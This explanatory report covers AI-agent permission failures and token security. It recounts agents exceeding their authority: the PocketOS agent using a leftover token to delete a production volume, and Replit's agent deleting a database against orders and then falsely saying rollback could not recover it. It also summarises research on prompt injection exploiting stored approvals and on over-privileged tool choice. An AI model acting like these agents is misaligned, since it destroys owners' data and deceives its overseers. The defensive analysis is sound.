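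A Railway account token has the same rights as its owner. Railway's guide to securing a production project describes an Editor role that can change settings but cannot delete services or projects. A token from a separate account with that role might have managed the domains without being able to delete the volume. But few small companies would set up a second account for one task, and Railway could have made this unnecessary by offering tokens limited to domains.

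### Five failures, fixed one at a time

The agent chose to delete a volume and could read a token that somebody had left on disk. The token allowed the deletion, Railway carried it out at once, and the backups seemed to disappear too. Fixing any one of these problems would have changed the outcome, but some fixes would have helped much more than others.

If the agent had stopped at the credential mismatch and asked for help, PocketOS would have lost nothing that day, but the token would still have been in the file for the next agent to find. Better models may make mistakes like this less often, but companies are also giving agents more work. If an agent made such a mistake in one task out of 10,000, a company that ran 50 tasks a day would expect one about every 200 days.

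If the agent had been unable to read the token, Railway would have refused the request, unless the agent found another token. Railway now advises customers to keep tokens in a protected store and never in the folder that holds their code. Its MCP server needs no token on disk, because the user signs in through a browser, chooses which projects the agent may reach and gets a short-lived token. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far in claiming that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The PocketOS agent also bypassed the server and called the API directly, which any agent can do if it can run commands and read a valid token.

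A shorter token lifetime would have helped only because the token was old. If the token had expired after 15 minutes, it would almost certainly have been useless by the time the agent found it. With a fresh token, the agent could still have deleted the volume, because the deletion took only 9 seconds.

A token limited to domains, or to staging, would have stopped the request even if the agent had found it and tried to use it. This fix works regardless of the agent's judgment or where people leave their files, but someone has to choose the right scope when creating the token, and nobody at PocketOS realized there was a choice to make.

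If Railway had delayed the deletion, PocketOS could have restored the volume the same afternoon, because Crane noticed the loss within minutes. The database would probably have been offline until then. A confirmation step could have prevented the outage too, but only if the agent could not complete it alone. Crane suggests typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. An agent can look up a name and type it, so only approval by message would be a barrier, provided the message reaches a person and the agent cannot answer it. A limit on the number of requests would not have helped, because the agent needed only one and Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 10,000 an hour.

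The last fix is to keep backups apart from the data they protect. With a separate daily backup that it could restore itself, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings and could have started to recover on Friday. PocketOS could not find a recent backup when it needed one, but some copy must have survived, because Railway restored the data. Abdelwahab explains that the API call also deleted the records of the backups, so the dashboard showed them as unavailable. Railway also keeps offsite "disaster backups" of every volume, but Abdelwahab does not specify which copy Railway used.

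PocketOS could have made its own copies, and some of the X users whom Computing mentions blamed the company as much as its suppliers. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now explains how to export a PostgreSQL database every night to separate storage that costs $0.015 per gigabyte a month. If each export takes up 10 gigabytes, keeping 30 of them costs

10 × 30 × $0.015 = $4.50 a month

plus a charge for transferring the data. However, the guide has customers create this storage in the same Railway project, so an agent with an account-wide token might be able to delete the database and the exports. A copy with another provider is safer, as long as the login for it is not also in a file that the agent can read.

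### What Railway changed

Railway already had a way to undo volume deletions, a 48-hour grace period introduced in August 2025 in *Image Upgrades, Passkeys, Restore Deleted Volumes* (Railway, 2025). Abdelwahab had explained how it works in an earlier post, *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. When someone deletes a volume in the dashboard, the system checks that they are an administrator and, if they use two-factor login, requires the second factor. It then schedules the deletion and emails the project's administrators. If somebody cancels within 48 hours, the system restores the volume; otherwise it destroys the disk.

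The simplified code in that post deletes a volume immediately unless the request asks for a delay and identifies both a user and a set of changes made in the dashboard. A direct API call probably lacked some of these. Before the incident, Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the command would permanently delete the volume and all its data. Abdelwahab calls this a legacy route, but the instructions presented it as the normal way to delete a volume through the API.

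Another customer had lost data this way on April 13. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and deleting the one that held production data. The customer does not mention an agent. A Railway employee quoted that warning in reply and explained that the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard, but did not mention the disaster backups. So the missing delay was dangerous for people too, and at least one Railway employee knew about it 11 days before PocketOS lost its database.

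After the PocketOS incident, Railway gave API deletions the same 48-hour grace period, as it announced on May 1 in *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (Railway, 2026). It also delayed deleting the backups. The same request today would probably cause only a short outage if someone noticed in time. If an agent deleted a volume at 5 p.m. on a Friday, the grace period would end at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

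Customers also have to use Railway's own restore process. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a customer reattached a deleted development volume by hand but still could not access the data.

### What the 48 hours do not cover

The grace period applies to deleting a volume but not to wiping one, which empties the disk and keeps the volume. In *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a customer who had replaced a production volume on May 7 learned that there was "no path forward" if they had wiped it. Railway's *Backups* still warns that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* (tlonny), a customer raised this danger well before the PocketOS incident.

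Railway's safeguards also don't cover commands run inside the database. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad), a children's science-education business lost its bookings, customer records and financial records to one SQL command. The business asked Railway to recover them, as Railway had done for PocketOS. A reply in the thread explained that the safeguards covered the loss of a volume, but this volume was intact and the command was valid. An agent with a powerful enough database login could do the same without a Railway token.

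Railway now offers a remedy for this. According to its changelog, it added point-in-time recovery for PostgreSQL on May 15. The feature keeps a continuous record of changes, which the customer can use to rebuild the database as it was at any moment in roughly the last four weeks. Railway builds the recovered version beside the original, so the customer can check it before switching over or copy back only the missing rows. If an agent has overwritten a few hundred prices, this is much better than returning the whole database to last night's state. But customers have to turn the feature on, and it cannot recover anything from before they do.

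Neither feature helps if someone has copied the data. Railway also hasn't changed its token types, so a token made for domains can still do far more than manage domains. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an unrelated intrusion into Railway's systems in October 2026, after which the company cancelled every user's sessions and tokens. This also disabled any forgotten tokens like the one at PocketOS.

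### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Nine months before the PocketOS incident, an agent made by Replit, a service for building and running apps, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. The database held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin wrote on X that he had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent told him that a rollback could not recover the data, but he tried one and it worked.

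That false statement is another reason not to rely on an agent's own account of an incident. A Replit user who believed it might have given up on data that was still recoverable.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and started work on a mode that would let the agent plan and discuss changes without making them. The separation addresses the main weakness in Lemkin's case, where the agent could change live data while developing the app. Separation would not have been enough at PocketOS, which already had a separate test environment, because the token the agent found also worked in production.

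## Approvals that outlast their task: studies of agent permissions

The token that the PocketOS agent found was left over from another job. Permissions can also remain in an agent's own settings. Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer, usually ask before a risky action, and many offer to remember the answer. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "residual authority" for a permission that outlasts the situation in which it was granted. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works in *Always-On Agents* and found more about how agents accumulate and retrieve information and permissions than about how they give them up.

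### How coding agents remember a yes

Zhang and colleagues examined how eight coding agents handle approvals. They read the source code, then checked their reading by approving an action and changing one detail of it at a time.

| Agent | What it stores | What a later action must match | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Approval | The opening words of the command | Across sessions and projects |
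| Gemini CLI | Approval | The command's name | Beyond the session |
| Goose | Approval | The tool's name | Beyond the session |
| OpenCode | Approval | The exact command | Within the project |
| Cline | A setting | The kind of action | Until someone changes it |
| Continue | A setting | The tool | Until someone changes it |
| OpenHands | Temporary approval | Not specified | Within the conversation |
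| Aider | Refusal | The same question | Not specified |

Suppose a developer lets Gemini CLI run `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes who may read one note. The agent stores the approval only as `chmod`, so it can later change the permissions on other files without asking. Codex stores more of the command but not the project or the reason for the approval.

Broad matches add up quickly. The researchers measured the share of actions that would normally need approval but no longer triggered a question after earlier tasks. In Goose, the share reached 100% after one task. In Gemini CLI, it was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. After 64 tasks, it was 12% in Codex and 11% in OpenCode, so OpenCode's exact matching did little better than Codex's method on these tasks.

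### What old approvals add to an attack

The researchers then tested whether stored approvals make prompt injection more dangerous. They used 508 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks. The earlier tasks were ordinary ones that the researchers had not chosen to help the attacker. An attack succeeds only if three things happen:

P(success) = P(agent tries) × P(no approval needed, if it tries) × P(action works, if it goes ahead)

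For GPT-4.1, this is 0.393 × 0.173 × 0.780, or 5.3%, after one earlier task, and 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or 27.9%, after 64 tasks. The model was about as likely to try the harmful action in both cases. The figure rose because the software around the model stopped asking for approval.

With no earlier approvals, the success rate was zero, but only because the test treated every request for approval as a barrier, when a real user might have granted it.

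The next table shows how often attacks succeeded after 64 tasks under three matching rules. For an email, "same scope" means any address at the same domain, and "same resource" means the same address.

| Model | Same tool | Same scope | Same resource |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.1% | 11.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.9% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7% | 9.6% | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.4% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
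| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude tried a harmful action in only one of the 508 cases, so stored approvals made little difference to its results. For the four models with the highest rates, narrower matching removed most of the danger. Limiting each approval to the task it was given for brought every rate to zero, but the test's design guaranteed this because every harmful action lay outside the user's current task.

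A second experiment used the real approval systems of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. The attacker changed something that an approved action relied on, so the same action now had a different effect. Stored approvals raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points across 55 cases. This figure does not estimate the risk in everyday use, because the researchers selected cases in which such a change was possible and deliberately collected the necessary approvals.

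Zhang and colleagues propose, but have not built, a defence called "context-bound authorization". The agent would store each approval with the circumstances that made the action acceptable, and ask again if those circumstances changed. For example, an approval to run a script could include a fingerprint of the script's contents. Choosing which circumstances to record is difficult, because an agent that records too few would miss relevant changes, while recording too many would bring back constant questions.

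### Choosing more power than the task needs

A broad permission does less harm if the agent rarely uses it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, tested how 11 models choose between tools with different powers. Each of their 544 scenarios offers six tools, any of which can complete the task alone. In one scenario, the agent has to record an employee's new manager. Three ordinary tools do this through the personnel system, while three more powerful ones bypass its checks, for example by writing directly to the database.

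The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, and a second call succeeds. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. In the database scenarios, the rate ranged from 1.2% for Claude to 67.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

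Failures caused much of this overreach. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in five scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. The PocketOS agent likewise used another token after an error.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. One Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7% after this training, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% with almost no loss on general tests.

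### Putting a price on permission

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites these results and proposes that agents consider permissions when they plan. Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the rights its task requires. Most systems apply it by allowing or refusing each request as it arrives. Under the elastic design, the agent also sees how much of its budget each option would use, how much its unused permissions are consuming, and why the system refused a request. It can return permissions early to save its budget.

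The agent starts with a few permanent permissions and gets others temporarily. Read access has a power of 1, write access 3 and administrative access 9, and a temporary permission lasts at most 60 minutes divided by its power. An agent can therefore get temporary read access for up to an hour, but write access for only up to 20 minutes.

The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Leaving aside the surcharge for repeated requests,

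cost per minute = total power borrowed ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination present)

Suppose an agent that has read untrusted text must repair a public software project. The untrusted text is one of the three dangerous elements, so the system charges 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units a minute for reading the code. Writing to a public project adds a second element, a way to send data out, so the charge for reading and writing together is 4 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 12 units a minute. Borrowing both for 20 minutes would use 240 units. If the agent instead borrows read access alone for six minutes and then both for another six, it uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units, with a surcharge raising the combined rate from 12 to 14. It also holds write access for 14 fewer minutes. The system refuses any request that would add the third element, whatever the agent's budget.

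These figures come from an illustration, but Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of the idea. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, they ran Yang and colleagues' scenarios on eight models, adding a permission class and a cost from 1 to 10 to each tool's description. Their results for Qwen3.5-397B were as follows.

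| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Costs | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Information about permissions alone mostly delayed the use of a powerful tool. The model tried each of the three ordinary tools once and switched after they all failed, although retrying any of them would have worked. The instruction probably helped more because it told the model to retry first. Giving the models irrelevant response times instead of information about permissions did not reduce early use of the powerful tool in any of the eight models, so the improvement came from the information about permissions.

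An agent can have a low rate of over-privileged choices and still leave many tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool too early in only 1.5% of scenarios, but it completed only 19.9% of them. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is safe but leaves the company to finish the job.

The models in this test faced no penalty for ignoring the costs. An enforced budget might influence them more, but nobody has tested the full elastic design. For now, visible costs are a simple addition to firm limits on what an agent can do.

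### Checking again when the change takes effect

An agent may read an approval, spend ten minutes preparing a change, and then make it even though someone has since withdrawn the approval. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a check at the last possible moment before the change. Suppose an accountant approves reducing invoice 42 from $500 to $450, and the database marks the invoice as version 7.

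1. The agent submits the exact change and identifies the approval.
2. Trusted software outside the model asks the approval service whether the approval is still valid, and the database which version of the invoice is current.
3. The software checks that the approval covers this invoice and this amount, that the facts behind it still hold, and that any required earlier steps are complete.
4. All this evidence must belong to the same approval.
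5. The database repeats the check and makes the change in one indivisible operation, so that nothing can alter in between.

The fourth step prevents software from combining details of two different approvals. Suppose a colleague edits the invoice, making it version 8. The accountant approves the reduction again for that version, then withdraws the new approval but forgets to withdraw the old one. This leaves a valid approval for version 7 and a withdrawn one for version 8. Software that checked validity and version separately could find a valid approval and an approval for version 8, then make the change even though no valid approval covers the current invoice.

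Santos-Grueiro identified 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on, such as a script's content, had changed.

Santos-Grueiro also tested how models respond when an approval or a related fact changes halfway through a task. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent finished the task with an unauthorised change.

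| Model | No warning | Warning | Could check the status |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests.)

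The three strongest models nearly always obeyed a warning, but only GPT regularly checked on its own. The final check blocked every unauthorised change by design, whatever the model did. It added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

The check covers only changes that pass through it, and someone must list every fact an approval depends on. If approvals and data are in separate services, the approval service issues a single-use reservation, which may remain valid for a short time after the approval is withdrawn. The check also cannot take back information the agent has already disclosed.

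### Passing on only part of one's rights

Agents increasingly delegate work to other agents, which raises the question of what each helper may do. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes a system that lets an agent pass on only the permissions a helper needs for its subtask.

Suppose a manager lets an agent read sales and returns for every region and update the forecast for one hour. The agent delegates the analysis of the north to a second agent, along with only the right to read northern sales for ten minutes. The second agent delegates a chart to a third, along with only the right to read the monthly totals for five minutes. An attacker who takes over the third agent can't use it to read the returns or change the forecast.

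A broker, a program outside the models, issues a new token each time one agent hands work to another. The token records the limits set so far, and its holder can add limits but not remove them. Only the agent that receives the token can use it. The broker checks the token at every tool call and logs the chain of agents back to the manager. Cancelling a token also cancels every token issued from it.

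In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised helper could perform an average of 1.5 of 8,100 possible actions. When every agent received the original token, the helper could perform all 8,100. The comparison is extreme, and the simulation assumed that somebody had defined each subtask correctly. A helper can still misuse the rights it has, and an attacker who can impersonate it to the broker can use its token.

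Dantuluri and Sundi also checked four widely used systems for building or connecting agents against eight requirements. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, so they have an interest in finding gaps.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Trace permissions back to a person | No | Partly |
| Narrow them at each hand-over | No | No |
| Tie tokens to their holder | No | Partly |
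| Issue short-lived tokens | No | Yes |
| Replace keys automatically | No | Partly |
| Cancel permissions promptly | No | Partly |
| Keep a log that resists tampering | No | No |
| Decide access outside the model | No | Partly |

These are default settings, and developers can add the missing controls. The researchers ran LangGraph, but they only read the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and the written rules of MCP. In a separate comparison of nine standards, they rated MCP differently on keys, cancellation and logs than they had here, so those three ratings are uncertain. No standard met all eight requirements.

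Servers in use do not always follow the written rules. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, examined 7,973 live servers and found that more than 40% offered tools without requiring a login. The study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

### How long a stolen token remains useful

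If a token lasts for a time L and a thief is equally likely to steal it at any moment, the average time left is

(1 ÷ L) × ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L ÷ 2

A 90-day token therefore has 45 days left on average, and a one-hour token has 30 minutes. Switching from 90-day to one-hour tokens cuts the average time left by a factor of 2,160.

Any delay before the thief uses the token widens the gap. If the delay is d, the average useful time falls to (L − d)² ÷ 2L. With a 20-minute delay, a one-hour token gives the thief an average of 13 minutes 20 seconds and has a one-in-three chance of having already expired. The same delay makes almost no difference to a 90-day token.

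Short token lifetimes therefore protect well against anyone who finds an old token, as the PocketOS agent did, but much less against a program that uses tokens as soon as it steals them.

The calculation also assumes that the thief cannot get another token. A thief who also steals a refresh token can keep getting new access tokens until the refresh token expires or someone cancels it. If the refresh token has a fixed life of 90 days, the average useful time is again 45 days, even if each access token lasts only an hour. A thief who remains inside the system that stores the tokens can take each new one. One break-in can also expose tokens for many companies, as it did at the sales tool Drift in 2025.

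### Broken jobs and tired users

Short-lived permissions can interrupt legitimate work. A two-hour nightly job will fail halfway through if its token expires after one hour and the job cannot renew it. If the job updates records one by one, it may leave half of them unchanged.

Automatic renewal solves this but requires another credential that the company must protect. A sensible arrangement is to keep that credential in a separate service that issues a narrow token for each run. The agent then never handles the long-lived credential, although an attacker who controls the agent could still misuse the current token. GitHub already lets approved programs obtain one-hour tokens limited to named repositories and permissions.

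People also tire of frequent requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. A better measure would be the share of malicious requests that people approve, which the paper lists as a question for future studies.

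Fatigue is also a reason for agents to store approvals. Deleting every approval at the end of a task removes leftover permissions, but it brings back the questions users wanted to avoid, and they may start approving requests without reading them. It makes more sense to reuse narrow approvals for actions that are easy to undo and ask each time about actions that are not, such as deleting a database or sending customer data outside the company. The elastic design also groups requests. In its simulated attack, the owner received 22 requests for private repositories as a single decision. During a task as simple as writing a summary, that group would look much stranger than any one of the requests alone.

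### What the rules and official advice say

The strictest rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) limit where a token works. Systems that follow the optional rules in *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) must request each token for a particular server. That server must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass tokens on. Under the July version's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client also must not reuse its stored credentials with a different token-issuing authorization service.

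The rules are looser about how much a token allows. Clients "should" request only the permissions they need, but they are not required to. Someone who steals a token cannot use it on other servers but can do everything it permits on the server it was issued for. Clients must keep refresh tokens confidential, and they cannot assume they will receive one, because the authorization service decides whether to issue it.

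OWASP, a software security non-profit, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Dantuluri and Sundi describe such lists as catalogues of risks. They can help a company decide what to check but do not enforce anything.

On May 1, 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on agentic AI (CISA, 2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), puts privilege first among five groups of risks, ahead of design, behaviour, structure and accountability. Its summary recommends introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks, with strict control of privileges, continuous monitoring and human oversight. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports that the agencies also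 advise against giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems. Letting an agent change a company's live customer database would be hard to reconcile with that advice unless its permissions were very narrow.

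## Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens and the systems behind them

Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, that talks to visitors on companies' websites. In 2025, one break-in at Drift exposed tokens for many companies. Companies typically connect Drift to their other systems to keep track of their dealings with customers, according to The Record. Hundreds had connected it to Salesforce, which stores customer records, sales and support requests.

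In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy records from customers' Salesforce databases. They then searched the records for passwords and keys to other services.

### From a code repository to customers' databases

Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* includes the company's statements from the time and a summary of Mandiant's investigation. The intrusion began on March 22, 2025. Between March and June, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections.

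In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attackers got into the GitHub account. In a later summary, Mandiant said the attackers used GitHub personal access tokens to look for secrets, and copied both code and stored credentials. One of those credentials may have given them access to the AWS environment, but Mandiant does not confirm this.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, dates the Salesforce thefts from August 8 to at least August 18. The attackers counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a database, then exported large amounts of data. The stolen tokens were valid, so the attackers did not need a flaw in Salesforce's software.

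On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesloft said at first that the incident affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The software company Elastic found its Salesforce data untouched but one email account exposed. Google advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as stolen. Salesloft took Drift offline on September 5 and brought it back on September 16.

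Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In early September, The Hacker News reported that 22 had confirmed an impact. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and the count of 22 excludes any organisation that was affected but had not disclosed it.

### Five days in Cloudflare's records

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, reconstructed what the attackers did in its Salesforce database.

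| Time (UTC) | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| August 12, 22:14 | Logged in with the stolen credential and listed the types of record |
| August 13, 19:33 | Looked up the structure of support cases and ran a first broad query |
| August 14, 00:17 | Counted accounts, contacts and users |
| August 14, 11:09 | Checked that this was the live system and looked up its usage limits |
| August 16, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
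| August 17, 11:11 | Started a bulk export of the cases from a new network address |
| August 17, 11:15 | Deleted the export job to hide the theft |

The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds. It contained the text of support cases and customers' contact details, but no attachments. Cloudflare does not ask customers for passwords or keys, but some had pasted them into their messages while trying to fix a problem. Cloudflare's staff searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for the company's own services. They replaced all the tokens and found no suspicious activity linked to them.

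### People used the agent's permissions

The attackers sent the queries themselves, from scripts running on other computers, so they did not need to trick Drift's model with prompt injection, the method used in the Supabase demonstration. The stolen tokens would have been just as dangerous if Drift had contained no AI.

The case still matters for agents because much of their usefulness comes from standing connections to other systems. A sales agent that can look up a visitor's past orders and record the conversation is more helpful than one that only chats. It also has to work at night, when nobody is there to sign in for it, so its supplier keeps tokens that let it connect. Anyone who steals those tokens can bypass the model, so making the model more careful would not stop them.

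Some agents can work without a live connection. During the investigation, Salesforce also cut off Salesloft's main sales product as a precaution. According to Clari/Salesloft, four AI agents in that product kept working from data they had already received and new activity from Salesloft, while a fifth, which summarises deals, used the last copy of the data from Salesforce. A company could prepare for such a cutoff by sending its supplier a nightly copy of a few chosen fields that leaves out the support cases.

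### How far the thefts spread

Investigators confirmed that the attackers moved from Drift to its customers' databases and found credentials there. It is less certain whether those credentials gave the attackers access to further systems.

According to Cloudflare's timeline, the attackers tested a token for a Cloudflare customer's account on August 9, three days before they first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce database, but the token was invalid. Cloudflare suggests that it may have come from another Drift customer. If so, the attackers were already trying one victim's credentials elsewhere a day after the thefts began.

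In November 2025, attackers reached Salesforce data through Gainsight, which makes customer relationship software. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce databases, according to CyberScoop. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* traces the breach to secrets from the Drift thefts, based on a claim by the criminal group ShinyHunters.

The group made a similar claim in 2026 about Telus Digital, which runs call centres and other support services for companies. Cybersecurity Dive reports that ShinyHunters said it had found Telus Digital's Google Cloud credentials in the Drift data. Telus Digital confirmed a breach but, according to CPO Magazine, did not disclose how the attackers got in.

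| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Salesloft's GitHub account → tokens stored by Drift | Confirmed, but some steps remain unexplained |
| Drift tokens → customers' Salesforce databases | Confirmed |
| Drift tokens → customers' email | Confirmed for a very small number of accounts |
| Salesforce records → credentials for other services | Confirmed |
| Tokens in Cloudflare's records → its customers' accounts | No suspicious activity found |
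| Drift data → Gainsight | Attackers' claim |
| Drift data → Telus Digital | Attackers' claim, though the breach itself is confirmed |

Both claims are plausible because the attackers were looking for this kind of credential. But a group that extorts companies also gains if its earlier victims believe that old stolen data is still dangerous.

### Why revoking the Drift tokens was not enough

If a Cloudflare customer had pasted an AWS key into a support case, the attackers would still have had a copy after Salesforce revoked the Drift token and they could no longer query the database. AWS would have continued to accept the key until the customer learned of the theft and cancelled it, because AWS had no way of knowing that the key had appeared in another company's support records.

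Salesloft and Salesforce warned Cloudflare on August 23, and Cloudflare warned its affected customers on September 2. A customer's key in the August 17 export could therefore have remained valid for 16 days before the customer knew it was at risk. Cloudflare could replace its own tokens sooner, but it could not cancel its customers' keys for other services.

Krebs on Security (2025) quotes Google's warning that the attackers could use the right credentials to enter victims' systems and those of their clients and partners. Some companies took time to recognise this risk. On September 4, the video company Brightcove updated its *Security Update Salesforce Salesloft Drift Incident* (2025) to tell customers to replace any passwords or API tokens they had shared with its support staff.

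### An employee's AI tool and the Vercel breach

In 2026, attackers used a token held by an AI tool to get into Vercel, which hosts websites and apps. The tool, AI Office Suite, used agents to build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let the agents act in their other applications. Context AI, which made the tool, reported in its *Security Update* (2026) that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

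In March, Context AI discovered an intruder in the tool's AWS environment and shut the environment down. In April, after receiving information from Vercel, it learned that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown, which would not have cancelled them.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter their Vercel account, and reached Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker read some customers' environment variables, which often contain API keys and database passwords. Customers had not marked these variables as "sensitive", a Vercel setting that prevents anyone from reading a value back. Vercel also warned that deleting a project would not remove the danger, because the stolen credentials might still give access to other systems.

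The two companies' accounts agree on the route, so this chain is better established than the ones from Drift to Gainsight and Telus Digital. Context AI also points out that Vercel's Google settings let an employee grant such broad access. Context AI has an interest in sharing the blame, but the point is fair, because requiring an administrator to approve new apps could have stopped the connection before there was a token to steal.

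### A worm that began in a coding session

An AI model played a more direct part in an intrusion that Mandiant investigated at an unnamed software provider. An attacker hijacked a developer's active session with an AI coding assistant, and the intrusion spread in five steps:

1. The assistant recommended an outside package, a bundle of ready-made code, that the attacker had poisoned.
2. The package installed a program that steals credentials, and the attacker collected GitHub OAuth tokens.
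3. The attacker released Shai-Hulud, a worm, which is a program that copies itself. It spread to about 100 of the company's internal code repositories, stealing secrets and source code.
4. The attacker poisoned a package published under the company's own name.
5. Another employee downloaded that package, which caused a second infection.

The assistant gave harmful advice, but an attacker had taken over its session. Mandiant does not make clear whether the developer or the assistant approved the installation.

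The Drift attackers had to search their stolen records and decide which credentials to try. A worm can do this much faster because it repeats the same steps automatically. If each infected repository led to three new ones, 121 repositories would be infected after four rounds (1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81). The real worm may not have needed several rounds, since a single developer's token might have reached all 100 repositories. In that case, limiting the token to the few repositories the developer was working on would have contained most of the damage.

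Mandiant recommends checking packages that an AI suggests against an approved list and a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file's contents. The list could have blocked the first package but probably not the second, which carried the company's own name. A checksum could have blocked both if the company had recorded the fingerprint of a clean version and did not automatically accept new ones. Mandiant also advises keeping long-lived tokens where coding tools cannot read them.

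### Tokens that work only for their proper holder

The attackers also tried to use a stolen Drift token to get into Okta's Salesforce account. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the company had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses. The attackers connected from a different address, so Salesforce refused them.

Drift's traffic came from known addresses, so other customers could have applied the same rule to it. But many online services do not offer such restrictions. Okta also had to route all its employees through a private network so that their connections came from approved addresses. And the rule would fail if attackers sent their queries from the supplier's servers. The Drift attackers might have been able to do this because they had broken into Drift's AWS environment.

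A more precise method ties each token to a secret key that only the proper holder has. Okta supports one version, called DPoP. The program creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the service that issues tokens. That service records the public key's fingerprint in the token. For each request, the program uses its private key to sign a short statement that includes the address it is calling and the time. The database accepts the token only if the signature matches the recorded key. A thief who copied only the token cannot produce the signature.

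This protects against the theft of a list of tokens, unless the thief also takes the private keys. If Drift had stored both in the same place, the attackers could have stolen both. A supplier can keep the private keys in special hardware that signs requests without revealing the keys, although an intruder who controls the supplier's software might still be able to use that hardware to sign requests.

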